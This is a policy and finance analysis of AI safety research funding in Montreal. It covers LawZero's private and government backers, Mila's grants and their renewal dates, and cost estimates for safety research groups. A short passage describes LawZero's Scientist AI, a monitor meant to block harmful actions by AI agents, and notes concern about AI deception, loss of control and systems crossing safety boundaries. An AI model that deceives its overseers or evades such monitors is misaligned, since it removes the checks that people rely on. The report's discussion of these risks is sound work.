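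On December 3, Solomon announced $2 million for CAISI to do research on cybersecurity. The aims are to develop new defences, understand attacks that use AI, detect threats earlier and make advanced AI agents more secure (Karadeglija, 2026, *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent*). Work on securing agents could count as advanced-AI safety, and Gidel's research on attacks would be relevant to it. However, the government assigned cybersecurity to the National Research Council when it set up CAISI, so the council may do most of the work. Solomon's announcement also did not specify whether the $2 million is the first part of the promised $50 million or a separate sum.

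## LawZero and the private and foreign money for safety research in Montreal

Mila's researchers lead projects worth about $525,000 under the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, started with about US$30 million in gifts (roughly $41 million at mid-2025 exchange rates), which is more than CIFAR's $27 million contract for AI safety research. Governments have since promised LawZero far more than its donors gave, but none of this money goes to Mila.

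### The founding gifts

LawZero became a legal entity in May 2025, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*. Bengio introduced it publicly in early June. Fortune (2025) described its aim as building safer models away from commercial pressures.

Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) names four donors:

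- Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who was a founding engineer of Skype
- Schmidt Sciences, a research funder founded by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google
- Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving
- the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the risks of AI

None of them is Canadian. News coverage of the launch gave only the total, so one donor could have provided most of the money.

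The Gates Foundation followed in August 2025 with a grant to develop benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero didn't disclose the amount, but *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that LawZero's total funding rose from US$30 million to more than US$35 million. The grant was therefore probably worth about US$5 million or less. By September 2026, LawZero (2026) also listed the chipmaker Nvidia among its philanthropic backers, again without an amount.

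LawZero launched with 15 staff. Bengio expected the US$30 million to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), or US$20 million a year (about $27 million Canadian). This is more than the $21.2 million that Mila reported from governments in 2025, though LawZero, unlike Mila, has to cover most of its researchers' pay. It is still about US$1.3 million a year for each of the original 15 employees, so LawZero must have planned to hire quickly, buy a lot of computing, or both.

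### Why the gifts were never going to be enough

LawZero wants to build what it calls Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. One use would be to check the behaviour of AI agents. Suppose an agent tries to change the security settings on a hospital's network. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the change would cause harm, and block it if that probability was above a set limit. It would also answer questions with probabilities instead of stating one answer as certain.

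The check depends on an accurate estimate, and a very capable agent might find a harmful plan that a simpler monitor rates as safe. Bengio told The Guardian that the monitor must be at least as smart as the agent it watches, a comment repeated in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He planned to start with open-source models, show that the method worked, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading commercial systems.

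LawZero's costs therefore depend partly on the largest AI companies. If they build more capable agents, LawZero will need a more capable monitor, which will probably cost more to train. According to Bengio, the first gifts were to pay for a demonstration. A foundation that can easily afford 15 researchers may be unable or unwilling to pay for the full-scale system.

### What Mila provides

Mila incubated LawZero, but neither organisation has put a dollar value on that help in its public announcements. In September 2026, LawZero described itself as "initially incubated" at Mila, which suggests it no longer depends on the institute.

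LawZero and Mila still share people. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported that many of LawZero's researchers had connections to Mila. The board that LawZero (2026) announced that January included Valérie Pisano, Mila's chief executive. Bengio, LawZero's scientific director, is still a professor at Université de Montréal and an adviser to Mila.

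Public money helped LawZero before any government promised it a grant, because Ottawa and Quebec had spent years funding the institute where Bengio built his group and LawZero got its start. Bengio also received a $100,000 award from CIFAR the month he launched LawZero. It supports work close to LawZero's, but it funds his university research and isn't part of LawZero's income.

Mila's students and professors can collaborate with LawZero, a well-funded safety group nearby, and some may find jobs there. But LawZero may also hire people Mila wants to keep, and both organisations are asking the federal government for money at about the same time. LawZero's board made fundraising and computing strategy two of its priorities for 2026. As a board member, Pisano helps oversee that fundraising while running Mila, whose own federal funding is up for renewal.

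### From a letter of intent to the federal budget

In February 2026, The Logic reported that Ottawa would support LawZero as it tried to expand. Catherine Saine, LawZero's vice-president of development and operations, couldn't yet say how much LawZero wanted from the federal government or in total. The Gentle Light's *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, a second-hand news summary, described a signed letter of intent and cited an unnamed source who put the amount under discussion at more than $100 million. The summary is weak evidence on its own, but it fits with what the government later announced.

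The same month, Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration on AI that identified LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, 2026). Germany had promised no money at that stage.

The federal strategy of June 2026, AI for All, didn't provide any either. In it, ISED praised LawZero and the Toronto AI company Cohere as evidence that Canada was working at the frontier of AI. ISED also promised to support research on Canadian foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products, as long as they had "safety at their core", but it gave no amount, recipient or date.

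The strategy's growth fund and computing money don't obviously suit LawZero either, since a non-profit has no shares to sell and the computing money is for small and medium-sized businesses. LawZero might qualify for one of these programmes under rules that ISED has yet to publish, but the strategy didn't commit any money to LawZero.

Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for LawZero on September 16, 2026, at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal. The money is for a larger international research team and more computing, and LawZero will open an office in Berlin. BetaKit reported that LawZero had "secured" the $300 million, but LawZero and Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, both gave that figure as a maximum.

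LawZero's announcement didn't include each country's share, the number of years or the name of a government programme. The federal budget in November committed $150 million to LawZero, according to a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG. This is half of the $300 million, so it is probably Canada's share, which would leave up to $150 million for Germany to provide.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Status |
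|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, Future of Life Institute and possibly others | About US$30 million | Raised |
| August 2025 | Gates Foundation | Not disclosed, probably about US$5 million or less | Grant announced |
| February 2026 | Canada | Not disclosed | Letter of intent |
| September 2026 | Canada and Germany | Up to $300 million | Announced |
| November 2026 | Canada | $150 million, probably half of the $300 million | Budget commitment |

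BetaKit linked LawZero's growing prominence to recent warnings from researchers at large AI companies that AI could kill everyone. LawZero also cited recent incidents in which AI systems crossed safety boundaries. These events may have helped LawZero get more money or get it sooner, but they can't explain Ottawa's initial interest, because Ottawa had already agreed to support LawZero in February.

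### When the public money could arrive

At the spending rate Bengio gave in 2025, the founding gifts would run out around the end of 2026. Another US$5 million would last about three more months, until March 2027. These dates are rough, because LawZero may have spent less than planned or raised more money from Nvidia or others, but they show why the timing of the federal money matters.

Canada's previous AI safety funding took seven months to go from the announcement to CIFAR's contract, and about seven more to reach the first winners. If an agreement with LawZero also took seven months from the November 2026 budget, it would start in June 2027. It could start sooner, because Ottawa and LawZero have been discussing the funding since at least February 2026.

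Neither government has announced how long its money must last. The $300 million would average $60 million a year over five years, more than double LawZero's initial planned spending, or $100 million a year over three. Canada's $150 million alone is three times the amount promised to the Canadian AI Safety Institute in AI for All, and more than five times CIFAR's contract for safety research.

Ottawa has therefore put most of its announced money for advanced-AI safety into one organisation with one main technical approach. Scientist AI could help control many systems that other developers build, but if it doesn't work, the government will have far less invested in alternatives. The money could have paid for 1,500 one-year projects the size of CIFAR's first awards, although Canada doesn't have enough experienced safety researchers to run that many, and small projects can't train a frontier-scale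 model.

Whether the $300 million counts as safety spending also depends on whether building a highly capable AI system is safety research. LawZero expects Scientist AI to speed up scientific discovery as well as monitor other systems. It said the work funded by the Gates Foundation's grant would likewise help create safety guardrails and be useful in drug discovery. LawZero considers reliability part of what makes an AI system capable, so it wouldn't separate safety work from capability work. A sceptic could reply that governments would want a powerful Canadian or German AI system even if it did little to control anyone else's.

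### Quebec and computing

LawZero's September 2026 list of supporters includes the governments of Canada and Germany but not Quebec's. Quebec has helped indirectly, through Mila and the university where Bengio works.

LawZero plans to set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with Hypertec and 5C, the two companies involved in Mila's planned research hub in LaSalle. Its announcement doesn't mention whether the equipment will be on the same site, or how much of the $300 million will pay for it. If LawZero gets a dedicated cluster, it can run long experiments without competing with researchers in other fields for computing time. Mila professors wouldn't automatically have access to it, so they might still need the shared federal clusters for their own safety research.

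### Private and foreign money for Mila itself

Companies and foreign funders also support Mila, but much of the money they have announced is for subjects other than safety. Mila said Google's $1.5 million, for example, would support basic research in areas such as climate change and sustainable agriculture, and help more students and faculty from underrepresented groups succeed in computing research. The money was part of $2.75 million that Google committed to Quebec's technology sector when it opened a new Montreal office. Pisano said Google's investment would help researchers advance responsible AI applications, but neither Google nor Mila set aside an amount for safety.

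In June 2026, Mila described three newer partnerships, without giving their value:

- With Mozilla, on inclusive AI development
- With ROOST, Mila's partner on the suicide-prevention tool, on protecting young people online
- With Cohere, on AI in Quebec French and testing models in several languages

Only the ROOST partnership is mainly about safety, and it falls under the broad definition. Testing models in several languages could also help find safety problems if the tests cover harmful answers as well as accuracy.

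Foreign governments have so far done little for safety research at Mila itself. Germany has promised support to LawZero rather than Mila, and Mila leads none of the Canadian projects in the UK-led Alignment Project.

These examples don't include all the money Mila's researchers receive. A foundation can fund a professor through her university, as a federal research council does, and that grant might not appear in Mila's accounts. Private support for safety research by Mila professors could therefore be well above the amounts Mila has announced. Donations to LawZero don't count toward this support, because LawZero is a separate organisation.

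### Foundations

LawZero's donors gave it millions of dollars within weeks of its incorporation, while Ottawa took about nine months to go from a letter of intent to a budget commitment. The donors had probably been talking to Bengio before May 2025, so the difference is smaller than it looks. But a foundation doesn't need to wait for a budget or a cabinet decision.

Private funders can also choose a risk that public funders consider too distant. LawZero launched with enough private money to work full time on deception and loss of control, while CIFAR's safety programme was starting mainly with nearer-term risks and spent much less on research into those two subjects.

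LawZero began with only a handful of known donors, several of whom have similar concerns about AI. If one lost interest, the others might be able to make up the difference, but if they all came to doubt Bengio's approach, he could lose much of his funding at once. Outsiders can't judge how serious that risk was without knowing how much each donor gave. The Gates Foundation made the group more varied because its grant is also meant to support scientific research.

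Private donors don't answer to voters. A few wealthy people and foundations can give tens of millions of dollars to one theory of AI safety while other researchers with good ideas get nothing. CIFAR's open competitions are slower and their awards smaller, but researchers can apply without knowing a wealthy donor.

### Companies

Companies have the chips and data centres used to train large models, which safety researchers often need more than money. They may also have private models, engineers and information about how customers use AI. LawZero can't build a monitor as capable as a leading commercial system without a large amount of computing power, which Hypertec and 5C can provide.

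Simon Ahdoot, Hypertec's chief executive, called the LawZero project the kind of partnership between government, capital and industry that AI needs. Jonathan Ahdoot, who heads 5C, said research at this level requires equally powerful infrastructure. Both statements are reasonable, but both companies stand to gain when LawZero buys more computing. ISED notes in the national strategy that Hypertec is the first Canadian manufacturer to receive a particular partner status from Nvidia. Some of what LawZero spends on equipment could therefore go to Nvidia, which is one of LawZero's donors.

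Nvidia could also benefit by selling more chips, since customers would probably need more of them if every AI agent needed a large second model to check its actions. This gives Nvidia a commercial reason to support LawZero's approach, even if it also cares about safety. It would have less reason to support a study that recommended training fewer or smaller models.

AI developers have a more direct conflict of interest. A company might welcome research that makes its chatbot more reliable but object to researchers publishing a dangerous flaw before it is fixed. Google's announced purposes for its gift to Mila don't include testing Google's own systems, so the gift doesn't show how Google or Mila would handle such a dispute. It would help if researchers had written rights to publish and to choose their research questions, and if several companies contributed so that no single one was essential.

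Bengio included AI labs among those who might pay for Scientist AI at full scale, although he founded LawZero to work away from commercial pressure. The Logic described LawZero as a non-profit with the atmosphere of a start-up and pointed to the large potential market for safe AI. If LawZero eventually sells its monitor to companies, it could become less dependent on donors, but it would also have a reason to build what customers will buy, which may not be the strictest possible safety check.

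### Governments

Public funding could give LawZero the scale Bengio wanted and some protection from commercial demands. It would also change who has the most influence over the organisation. If Canada and Germany pay the full $300 million, they will have provided about 86% of LawZero's known funding, which includes the first US$35 million in gifts. Only very large additional donations would reduce that share much.

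LawZero has said that its non-profit status insulates it from market and government pressures. That status prevents a government from buying shares in it or demanding profits, but a government could still delay a payment or refuse to renew a grant, which could seriously threaten an organisation that depends on public money for most of its budget.

The ministers who announced the funding gave several reasons for it. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, wanted to strengthen the country's sovereign AI capacity and ensure the next generation of AI was built safely. Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, mentioned jobs, competitive industries and responsible development. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, came closest to LawZero's original concern when he called its approach an alternative to potentially uncontrollable AI agents, but he also wanted greater technological sovereignty.

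These goals don't necessarily conflict with safety research. An office in Berlin and a cluster in Canada would affect where LawZero works more than what it studies. Pressure to produce something useful for industry could change its research more, especially if the next payment depended on it. ISED wrote in AI for All that safe-by-design research could produce world-leading solutions if "scaled commercially". Under that pressure, LawZero might spend more effort on a monitor for current products and less on systems that companies haven't built yet.

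Ottawa also supports Cohere and promotes it in the same passage of the strategy as LawZero. If LawZero found a serious flaw in a Cohere model, publishing it could embarrass the government. The government would have good reason to welcome the finding, since its strategy depends on public trust in AI, but officials might still prefer LawZero to keep quiet until Cohere had fixed the problem.

LawZero's governance offers some protection, since none of the six directors it named in January 2026 had a current position with a listed donor or government. Having two government funders may also help, because LawZero could keep working on a smaller scale if one withdrew. But each government can attach its own conditions, and a dispute between them could delay both payments.

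Bengio says publicly that safety is part of building capable AI, so scientific progress and public safety should advance together. This helps explain why a government focused on economic growth would pay for LawZero, but it doesn't settle what would happen if safety research led to a conclusion that was bad for business or national prestige. LawZero could more easily publish such a conclusion if its agreements guaranteed that right and if it kept enough private funding to pay its researchers during a dispute over government payments.

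## Mila's public income: size, mix and stability

Mila has relied on government funding since it became a non-profit, though it also earns money from companies and tenants. The federal government has replaced Quebec as its larger public funder. Several of Mila's grants and contracts have ended before either government had confirmed what would replace them. LawZero, by comparison, began with private gifts but expects to rely mostly on public money.

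### What governments paid in one year

Organisations that lobby Canada's federal government must disclose the government funding they receive. Mila listed five funders in its lobbying registration of July 29, 2025, which the Investigative Journalism Foundation republished.

| Payer | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | $7,873,865 | 37.1% |
| Quebec's economy ministry | $7,244,000 | 34.1% |
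| ISED | $5,869,931 | 27.7% |
| National Research Council | $124,983 | 0.6% |
| City of Montreal | $116,363 | 0.5% |
| Total | $21,229,142 | 100% |

The published entry doesn't name the financial year, but it is almost certainly 2024–25, which had ended four months earlier. Quebec's payment is close to the $7 million yearly limit that applied until March 2025. The National Research Council's payment also fits that year. According to the Government of Canada's *NRC-IRAP interactive visit program at MILA*, the council's contract with Mila ran from April 2024 to March 2026 and was worth $299,000 after amendments that added $179,000 and a second year. The first year was therefore probably worth about $120,000. Under the contract, the council's advisers can send small companies to Mila for coaching in machine learning.

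The registration covers only money paid to Mila itself, not grants or chair funding paid to its professors' universities, but it is a reasonable guide to the funding the institute can count on.

If we count all of CIFAR's payments to Mila as federal money, Ottawa provided 65% of the total and Quebec 34%. That slightly overstates the federal share, because CIFAR gets about 30% of its funding from non-federal sources, according to ISED. If CIFAR's payments to Mila had the same mix, the federal share would be 54%. The true figure is probably much closer to 65%, since most of what CIFAR pays Mila comes from the national AI strategy.

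### A budget of $57 million

Mila reported revenue of $57.2 million and expenses of $54.7 million for 2024–25. The $21.2 million in the registration is 37% of that revenue, but governments probably provided more than half.

A chart from Mila divides its revenue into government grants, industry contracts, leasing, other income and a bookkeeping item for past grants that paid for buildings and equipment. The largest slice is 62.5% and the next is 22.5%, or about $12.9 million. Mila listed $21.2 million in government grants in its registration, which is too much for any slice but the largest. Government grants must therefore have come to about $35.7 million, $14.5 million more than Mila listed.

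Most of the missing money is probably federal. ISED found that 53% of Mila's revenue came from non-federal sources, so 47% came from Ottawa. That share of $57.2 million is about $26.9 million, almost twice the $13.9 million in the registration. Subtracting it from the $35.7 million leaves $8.9 million for Quebec and Montreal, not far above the $7.4 million that Mila listed for them.

There are a few ways Mila could have recorded $13 million in federal money that it didn't list. It may have received federal grants for students or computing through universities or the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, and may not have counted those organizations as government funders. Non-profits also often record a grant as revenue when they spend it, which can be a year or more after they receive it. The two percentages may not be exactly comparable, since ISED doesn't say which year its 53% describes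 or what it counted as revenue.

Estimating Mila's budget from the registration alone can be misleading. If the $13.9 million were all of Mila's federal money and made up 47% of its revenue, the total would be about $29.5 million, with some $8 million coming from outside government. By Mila's own figures, the total is almost twice as high, and about $21.4 million of it is income other than government grants.

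Industry contracts probably account for the $12.9 million share. Mila also rents space to companies. Mila (2023) said, for example, that the biotechnology company Amgen was setting up a laboratory in its building. This income gives Mila some protection if a government cuts its grant, but a company that pays for a drug-discovery project expects work on drug discovery, so Mila can spend only what is left after the project's costs on something else.

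Mila raised nearly $2 million in private donations during 2024–25 to support Bengio's work on AI safety, public policy and reducing risks. That is almost four times the $525,000 that Mila's researchers have won from CIFAR's safety programme, though some of the donations paid for policy work. Mila also spent about $2.6 million on LawZero as a special project, and excluded both this spending and the matching revenue from its main totals. If Mila's financial year ends in March, it spent this money before LawZero legally existed. The project probably grew out of Safe AI for Humanity, a research team that Bengio launched in June 2024, according to Mila's *Impact Report 2023-2024* (2024). The donations may have paid for part of the LawZero spending, so adding the two figures could count some money twice.

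### From mostly Quebec to mostly Ottawa

Bengio described the opposite balance in testimony to a House of Commons committee, probably in 2022. He said that two thirds of the investment in Mila came from the provincial government and one third from the federal government. He credited Quebec with deciding to "double down" on AI after Ottawa launched its national strategy. The transcript is on openparliament.ca, which republishes parliamentary debates.

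His figures closely match what the two governments had promised. In 2018, Quebec announced up to $80 million for Mila over five years. According to Mila's 2021 brief, Quebec's share of the first federal strategy was $44 million. The total is $124 million, of which 65% is provincial. That is $16 million a year from Quebec and $8.8 million a year from Ottawa.

By 2024–25, Quebec was paying $8.8 million a year less than it had promised in 2018, and federal payments were $5.1 million higher. Together, these changes made Ottawa the larger funder, with roughly two thirds of the shift coming from the smaller Quebec grant. That reduction alone would have lowered Quebec's share from 65% to 45%, while the federal increase alone would have lowered it to 54%.

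ISED's business contract accounts for the rest. ISED paid Mila $5.9 million under it in 2024–25, more than the whole federal increase, and this funding did not exist before the second phase of the strategy. The federal share of Mila's public income therefore grew without a matching increase in federal money for research.

The comparison depends on how much Quebec paid after 2018. If it paid only the $32.5 million in the 2019 decree, it provided about $6.5 million a year, or 42% of the combined total. Bengio's statement would then have been quite inaccurate, so it is some evidence that Quebec paid Mila more than the decree shows. The evidence is weak because he may have been repeating the announced totals.

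The balance between Quebec and federal funding has probably moved part of the way back since 2025. If Quebec's $36 million grant covers three years, it provides $12 million a year. ISED's computing contract adds about $4.9 million a year in federal funding. On those figures, and with other funding unchanged, Quebec would provide about 39% of Mila's public income and the federal government almost all the rest.

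### The same money after inflation

Canadian consumer prices rose about 21% between 2018 and 2024, so the table converts the yearly totals to 2024 dollars. The first row is a high estimate of what Mila received, because it uses the maximum that Quebec promised and the federal money for the whole province.

| Period | Quebec | Federal | Total | Total in 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly average promised from 2018 | $16 million | $8.8 million | $24.8 million | $29.9 million |
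| 2024–25, reported by Mila | $7.2 million | $13.9 million | $21.1 million | $21.1 million |
| 2025–26, estimated | $12 million | $18.8 million | $30.8 million | $30.2 million |

On these figures, Mila's public income in 2024–25 was 29% below the level promised in 2018, after adjusting for inflation. It returned to the promised level in 2025–26, but that year's total includes the computing contract, which pays for a cluster that researchers across Canada will share. Without the contract, the total is about $25 million in 2024 dollars, 15% below the promised level.

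If Quebec paid only $6.5 million a year after 2018, the first total would be about $18.5 million in 2024 dollars, and public funding would have risen by 14% by 2024–25. Outsiders can't tell whether Mila had a serious cut or a gradual increase in public funding until Quebec or Mila publishes the payments for those years.

Inflation has eroded the fixed grants. Quebec's $7 million limit stayed the same for three years and lost about 6% of its value between the first year and the last. The $162.2 million for academic talent in the strategy's second phase averages about $16 million a year over ten years. By 2024, that amount bought about 12% less than when the federal government promised it in 2021.

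Mila has also grown much faster than its funding. It had about 300 researchers when it became a non-profit and more than 1,300 by late 2024. In the following year its revenue rose by 3.3%, roughly 1% after inflation, while the number of professors rose by about a quarter, from 159 to 197. Universities cover most of the new professors' pay, so Mila's budget doesn't need to grow at the same rate. But the professors and their students use the same building, computers and engineers, and Mila now has less to spend on each of them.

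### When each stream ends

Mila's public funding comes from sources whose terms overlap, so it has never depended on a single renewal. Only CIFAR's second-phase funding was planned to last ten years.

| Money | Start | End | Renewals and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, first phase | 2017–18 | 2021–22 | Overlapped with the second phase |
| Quebec's 2018 promise | 2018–19 | About 2022–23 | Payments after the first year unclear |
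| National Research Council contracts | 2018–19 | March 2026 | At least four contracts, all amended |
| CIFAR, second phase | 2021–22 | March 2031 | Chair money fully committed by May 2026 |
| ISED business contract | April 2021 | March 2027 | Extended by one year |
| Quebec's 2023 grant | April 2022 | March 2025 | Next grant announced 11 months later |
| CIFAR's AI safety programme | November 2024 | March 2029 | Pays researchers who win competitions |
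| ISED computing contract | April 2025 | March 2029 | Still in its first term |
| Quebec's 2026 grant | Probably April 2025 | Probably March 2028 | Term not published |

Governments can deal with funding gaps by setting a contract's start date before the date it is signed. ISED and Mila signed the business contract in February 2022, but ISED's amended entry lists a start date of April 19, 2021, the day of that year's federal budget. Mila could probably claim some costs from before it signed. This protects an institute from losing money during a long negotiation, provided it can pay its staff in the meantime and is confident that the government will eventually sign.

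The National Research Council's contracts are tiny by comparison, but their history is typical. Mila has kept this funding for years, but has never had long-term assurance that it would continue. ISED's register of agreements includes earlier council contracts from 2018, either 2020 or 2021, and 2022. The parties amended the 2022 contract three times, adding $120,000 and another year, and then amended the next contract in much the same way.

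Each professor's chair award has its own term, so the March 2031 end date does not show when each award ends. CIFAR has said only that all current chairs have funding until at least March 2027. However, it renewed 13 of Mila's chairs in 2023–24, 14 in 2024–25 and another five in May 2026. If each renewal was for the full five years, those 32 professors have funding until at least late 2028. They hold about three quarters of the 43 chairs in CIFAR's directory and announcements.

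The number of chairs may have fallen. In 2023, Mila counted 53 active chairs, ten more than appear in those lists. Some professors may have left or reached the end of their terms, or the lists may be incomplete. Losing ten chairs would cost Mila's researchers about $1.1 million a year at the average value of the May 2026 awards, even though CIFAR's overall budget hadn't changed.

### What happens in March 2027

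Several sources of Mila's public funding end or could end around the close of the 2026–27 fiscal year. ISED's business contract ends on March 31, 2027, and some chairs could run out of money from the same date. Quebec's innovation strategy, which provided the last two provincial grants, also ends in 2027. If the $36 million grant was meant to last only as long as the strategy, it will end then too. IVADO's new research clusters start on March 1, 2027, so professors in the current safety cluster may have to replace their university funding at about the same time.

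Mila's commercialisation contract with ISED is the clearest risk to its public income. Hemmadi reported in January 2026 that the institutes' federal money for commercialisation would expire that March, but ISED had already extended Mila's contract by a year. In 2024–25, ISED's payments made up 28% of the public money listed in Mila's registration and about 10% of its total revenue. The $130 million in AI for All makes replacement funding likely, but it may not arrive before the extended contract ends.

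By a rough estimate, Mila and its professors have about $20.6 million in public money committed for 2027–28 if Quebec's grant runs another year, and about $8.6 million if it ends in March 2027. The grant would provide $12 million. The contract for a computing cluster should provide about $4.9 million, and the 32 recently renewed chairs about $3.6 million at the May 2026 average.

These figures show how much Mila could safely promise before governments decide whether to renew its funding. They are not forecasts of what Mila will receive, because governments will probably renew at least some of the funding. An institute that expects $31 million but has only $8.6 million committed can't responsibly offer many people long contracts.

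Mila could absorb some delay in funding. It ran surpluses of $4.5 million in 2023–24 and $2.4 million in 2024–25. If it kept both in cash, the $6.9 million would cover about 14 months of ISED's business payments at the 2024–25 rate. Mila could also cut back its services to companies, which the contract pays for. But the surplus shrank by almost half in a year because expenses rose more than twice as fast as revenue, and Mila couldn't cover the absence of both a federal contract and a provincial grant for long.

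High staff costs make a funding gap harder to manage. ISED found that organisations funded through the national AI strategy spent 61% of their revenue on wages, compared with 41% at similar organisations it funds. Organisations can postpone buying equipment or hiring until funding arrives, but if Mila lets experienced engineers go in the meantime, it may not get them back.

### How much warning Mila gets

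Mila has had very different amounts of notice about contract extensions. ISED extended the business contract on March 14, 2025, more than a year before it was due to end. The National Research Council made its latest amendment a week later, ten days before its contract was originally due to end, although an earlier amendment may already have granted the extension.

Quebec has been slower. It approved the 2023 grant late, and 11 months passed between the end of that grant in March 2025 and the next announcement. The $22 million in the 2025 provincial budget gave Mila good reason to expect more money, but Mila had to operate for most of the year without an agreement.

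Even CIFAR's ten-year funding has been less predictable than its length suggests. ISED reported several amendments to CIFAR's funding timelines, in addition to its deferrals. These changes can let CIFAR keep money it couldn't spend on time, but they also mean that the amounts and dates of payments can vary. Interviewees also cited high turnover among the ISED staff who manage the agreements as a difficulty.

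People interviewed for ISED's evaluation of the strategy wanted longer-term federal funding for the institutes and industry clusters, more flexibility in how to spend the money and better coordination between federal and provincial funders. ISED recorded the request for longer-term funding but didn't include it in its three recommendations, which dealt with coordination between programmes, smoother computing projects and support for CIFAR's international work on subjects such as responsible AI.

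That last recommendation shows why even a long agreement can leave an institute with secure money that it can't use for a new problem, if the agreement's purposes are narrow. International discussion of responsible AI grew much faster than the government had expected when it wrote the strategy in 2021. CIFAR staff and others said the strategy hadn't provided for this work, so CIFAR and its partners had to pay for it from their own budgets.

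Shorter agreements may also have an advantage for safety research, because each renewal gives a government a chance to add a safety requirement. A ten-year agreement signed in 2021 would probably have locked in priorities from before ChatGPT. A long agreement with a review halfway through could keep researchers' pay secure and still let the government change part of the agreement's purpose.

Ottawa has occasionally acted early. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said he had updated the national strategy two years before its scheduled renewal. But the government still has to sign agreements with CIFAR and the institutes before it can pay out any money under the plan. Every grant and contract in the calendar will have ended before a doctoral student who starts at Mila in September 2027 finishes a four-year degree.

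## What safety research costs and what public money could cover

A doctoral student is the cheapest researcher a safety group can hire. Engineers cost several times as much, and a group that works with large AI models also needs expensive computers. The amount of research that public money can fund therefore depends heavily on the kind of group.

### The price of people and computers

In 2026–27, supervisors in McGill's anatomy department pay each doctoral student a stipend of at least $32,000, according to the university's *Funding and Support*. Computer science students may receive more or less, because McGill has no university-wide minimum and funding varies by programme and faculty, according to its *Funding Expectations*. Students from abroad can also cost more because their tuition is higher.

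A reasonable assumption for a postdoctoral researcher's salary is $70,000 a year, but employers also pay for benefits. In its *Legal Counsel* job advertisement, the non-profit LawZero offers 4% of salary towards retirement and another 8% for savings or bonuses. Adding the same 12% brings the cost of a postdoc to $78,400, before payroll taxes and health insurance.

Research engineers build and maintain the software for large experiments. At an assumed salary of $130,000, an engineer costs $145,600 after adding the same 12%. A technology company that pays double would spend about $291,000 on the same person. Companies offer far more to a few famous researchers, but most safety groups don't need to hire them.

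Computing is harder to price because university researchers often use public clusters without paying by the hour. The TamIA cluster in Quebec City cost $21.6 million for 75 servers, or $288,000 each. If a server lasts four years, that is $72,000 per server per year. The full cost could be higher because the clusters also need electricity and technicians.

| Input | Cost per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
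| Doctoral student | $32,000 | Minimum stipend in one McGill department |
| Postdoctoral researcher | $78,400 | Assumed salary of $70,000 plus 12% |
| Research engineer | $145,600 | Assumed salary of $130,000 plus 12% |
| The same engineer at a company | $291,200 | Assumed to be double |
| One AI server | $72,000 | TamIA's cost per server, spread over four years |

At these prices, a $100,000 Catalyst award from CIFAR pays for one postdoc and leaves $21,600 for everything else. Two postdocs, the most a Catalyst award is meant to support, would cost more than the award. An Alignment Project award of $165,000 just covers two postdocs.

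### Three programmes

The smallest programme is a group of ten people: a professor, six doctoral students, two postdocs and an engineer. They have one server, which is enough to run and modify openly available models of moderate size but not to train a large model from scratch.

The second is a programme of 50 people across Mila: five professors, 20 doctoral students, ten postdocs, 12 engineers and three managers, who each cost as much as an engineer. The group shares 20 servers, enough to run several demanding experiments at once.

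The third estimate is for an organisation of 100 people. Sam Ramadori, LawZero's co-president and executive director, told The Logic in July 2026 that LawZero had roughly 40 staff, expected to have 100 within a year, and could eventually have well over 300. In February, Evan Solomon had said it was raising money to grow to more than 200 (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). The estimate assumes that each of the 100 people costs as much as a research engineer and that together they use 200 servers.

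Universities pay the professors in the first two programmes, so their salaries aren't in the totals. Each total includes 10% for travel, software, fees for using commercial models and other expenses.

| | Group of ten | Programme of fifty | Organisation of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and stipends | $0.49 million | $3.61 million | $14.56 million |
| Computing | $0.07 million | $1.44 million | $14.40 million |
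| Other costs | $0.06 million | $0.50 million | $2.90 million |
| Total per year | $0.62 million | $5.55 million | $31.86 million |

The average cost per person rises from about $62,000 in the professor's group to $111,000 in the institute-wide programme and $319,000 in the independent organisation, largely because the first two have many students and don't pay their professors.

The third total may be too low. Bengio's original plan for LawZero implied spending about $27 million a year, when it had only 15 staff. LawZero may also need to pay experienced researchers much more than $130,000. At double the pay, the yearly total would be about $48 million.

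### How the UK compares

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that leads the Alignment Project, has more than 100 technical staff. Bengio is on its advisory board. At the assumed cost of a Montreal engineer, 100 staff would cost $14.6 million a year in pay alone, more than twice the $6.1 million a year that CIFAR's safety contract provides on average. British salaries differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

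A 50-person programme at Mila would be less than half the size of the UK institute's technical team, and 20 of its members would be students. It could do useful work on a few problems, but it couldn't test new models as widely as a government team of 100.

The UK institute also launched a £5 million fund for outside researchers, offering up to £200,000 per project, according to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. The maximum grant is about $370,000 at 2025 exchange rates, enough to pay two postdocs and an engineer for a year with some left for computing. The whole fund is worth about $9 million, roughly double what CIFAR has awarded through its entire safety programme.

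### What existing and promised money would cover

Mila's researchers had at most about $830,000 earmarked for safety in their best year so far, which began in mid-2025. Five Mila professors whose work involves safety also hold chairs worth an estimated $570,000 a year in total.

The June 2026 promises could add about $1.2 million a year. Of this, $650,000 would come from the $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, if CIFAR and Mila received the same shares as before. The other $570,000 or so would come from new research chairs. This assumes that Mila got 30% of 57 additional chairs, or 17, and that five of the professors holding them worked on safety.

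| Source | Per year | Group of ten | Programme of fifty | Organisation of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earmarked money in the best year | $0.83 million | 133% | 15% | 3% |
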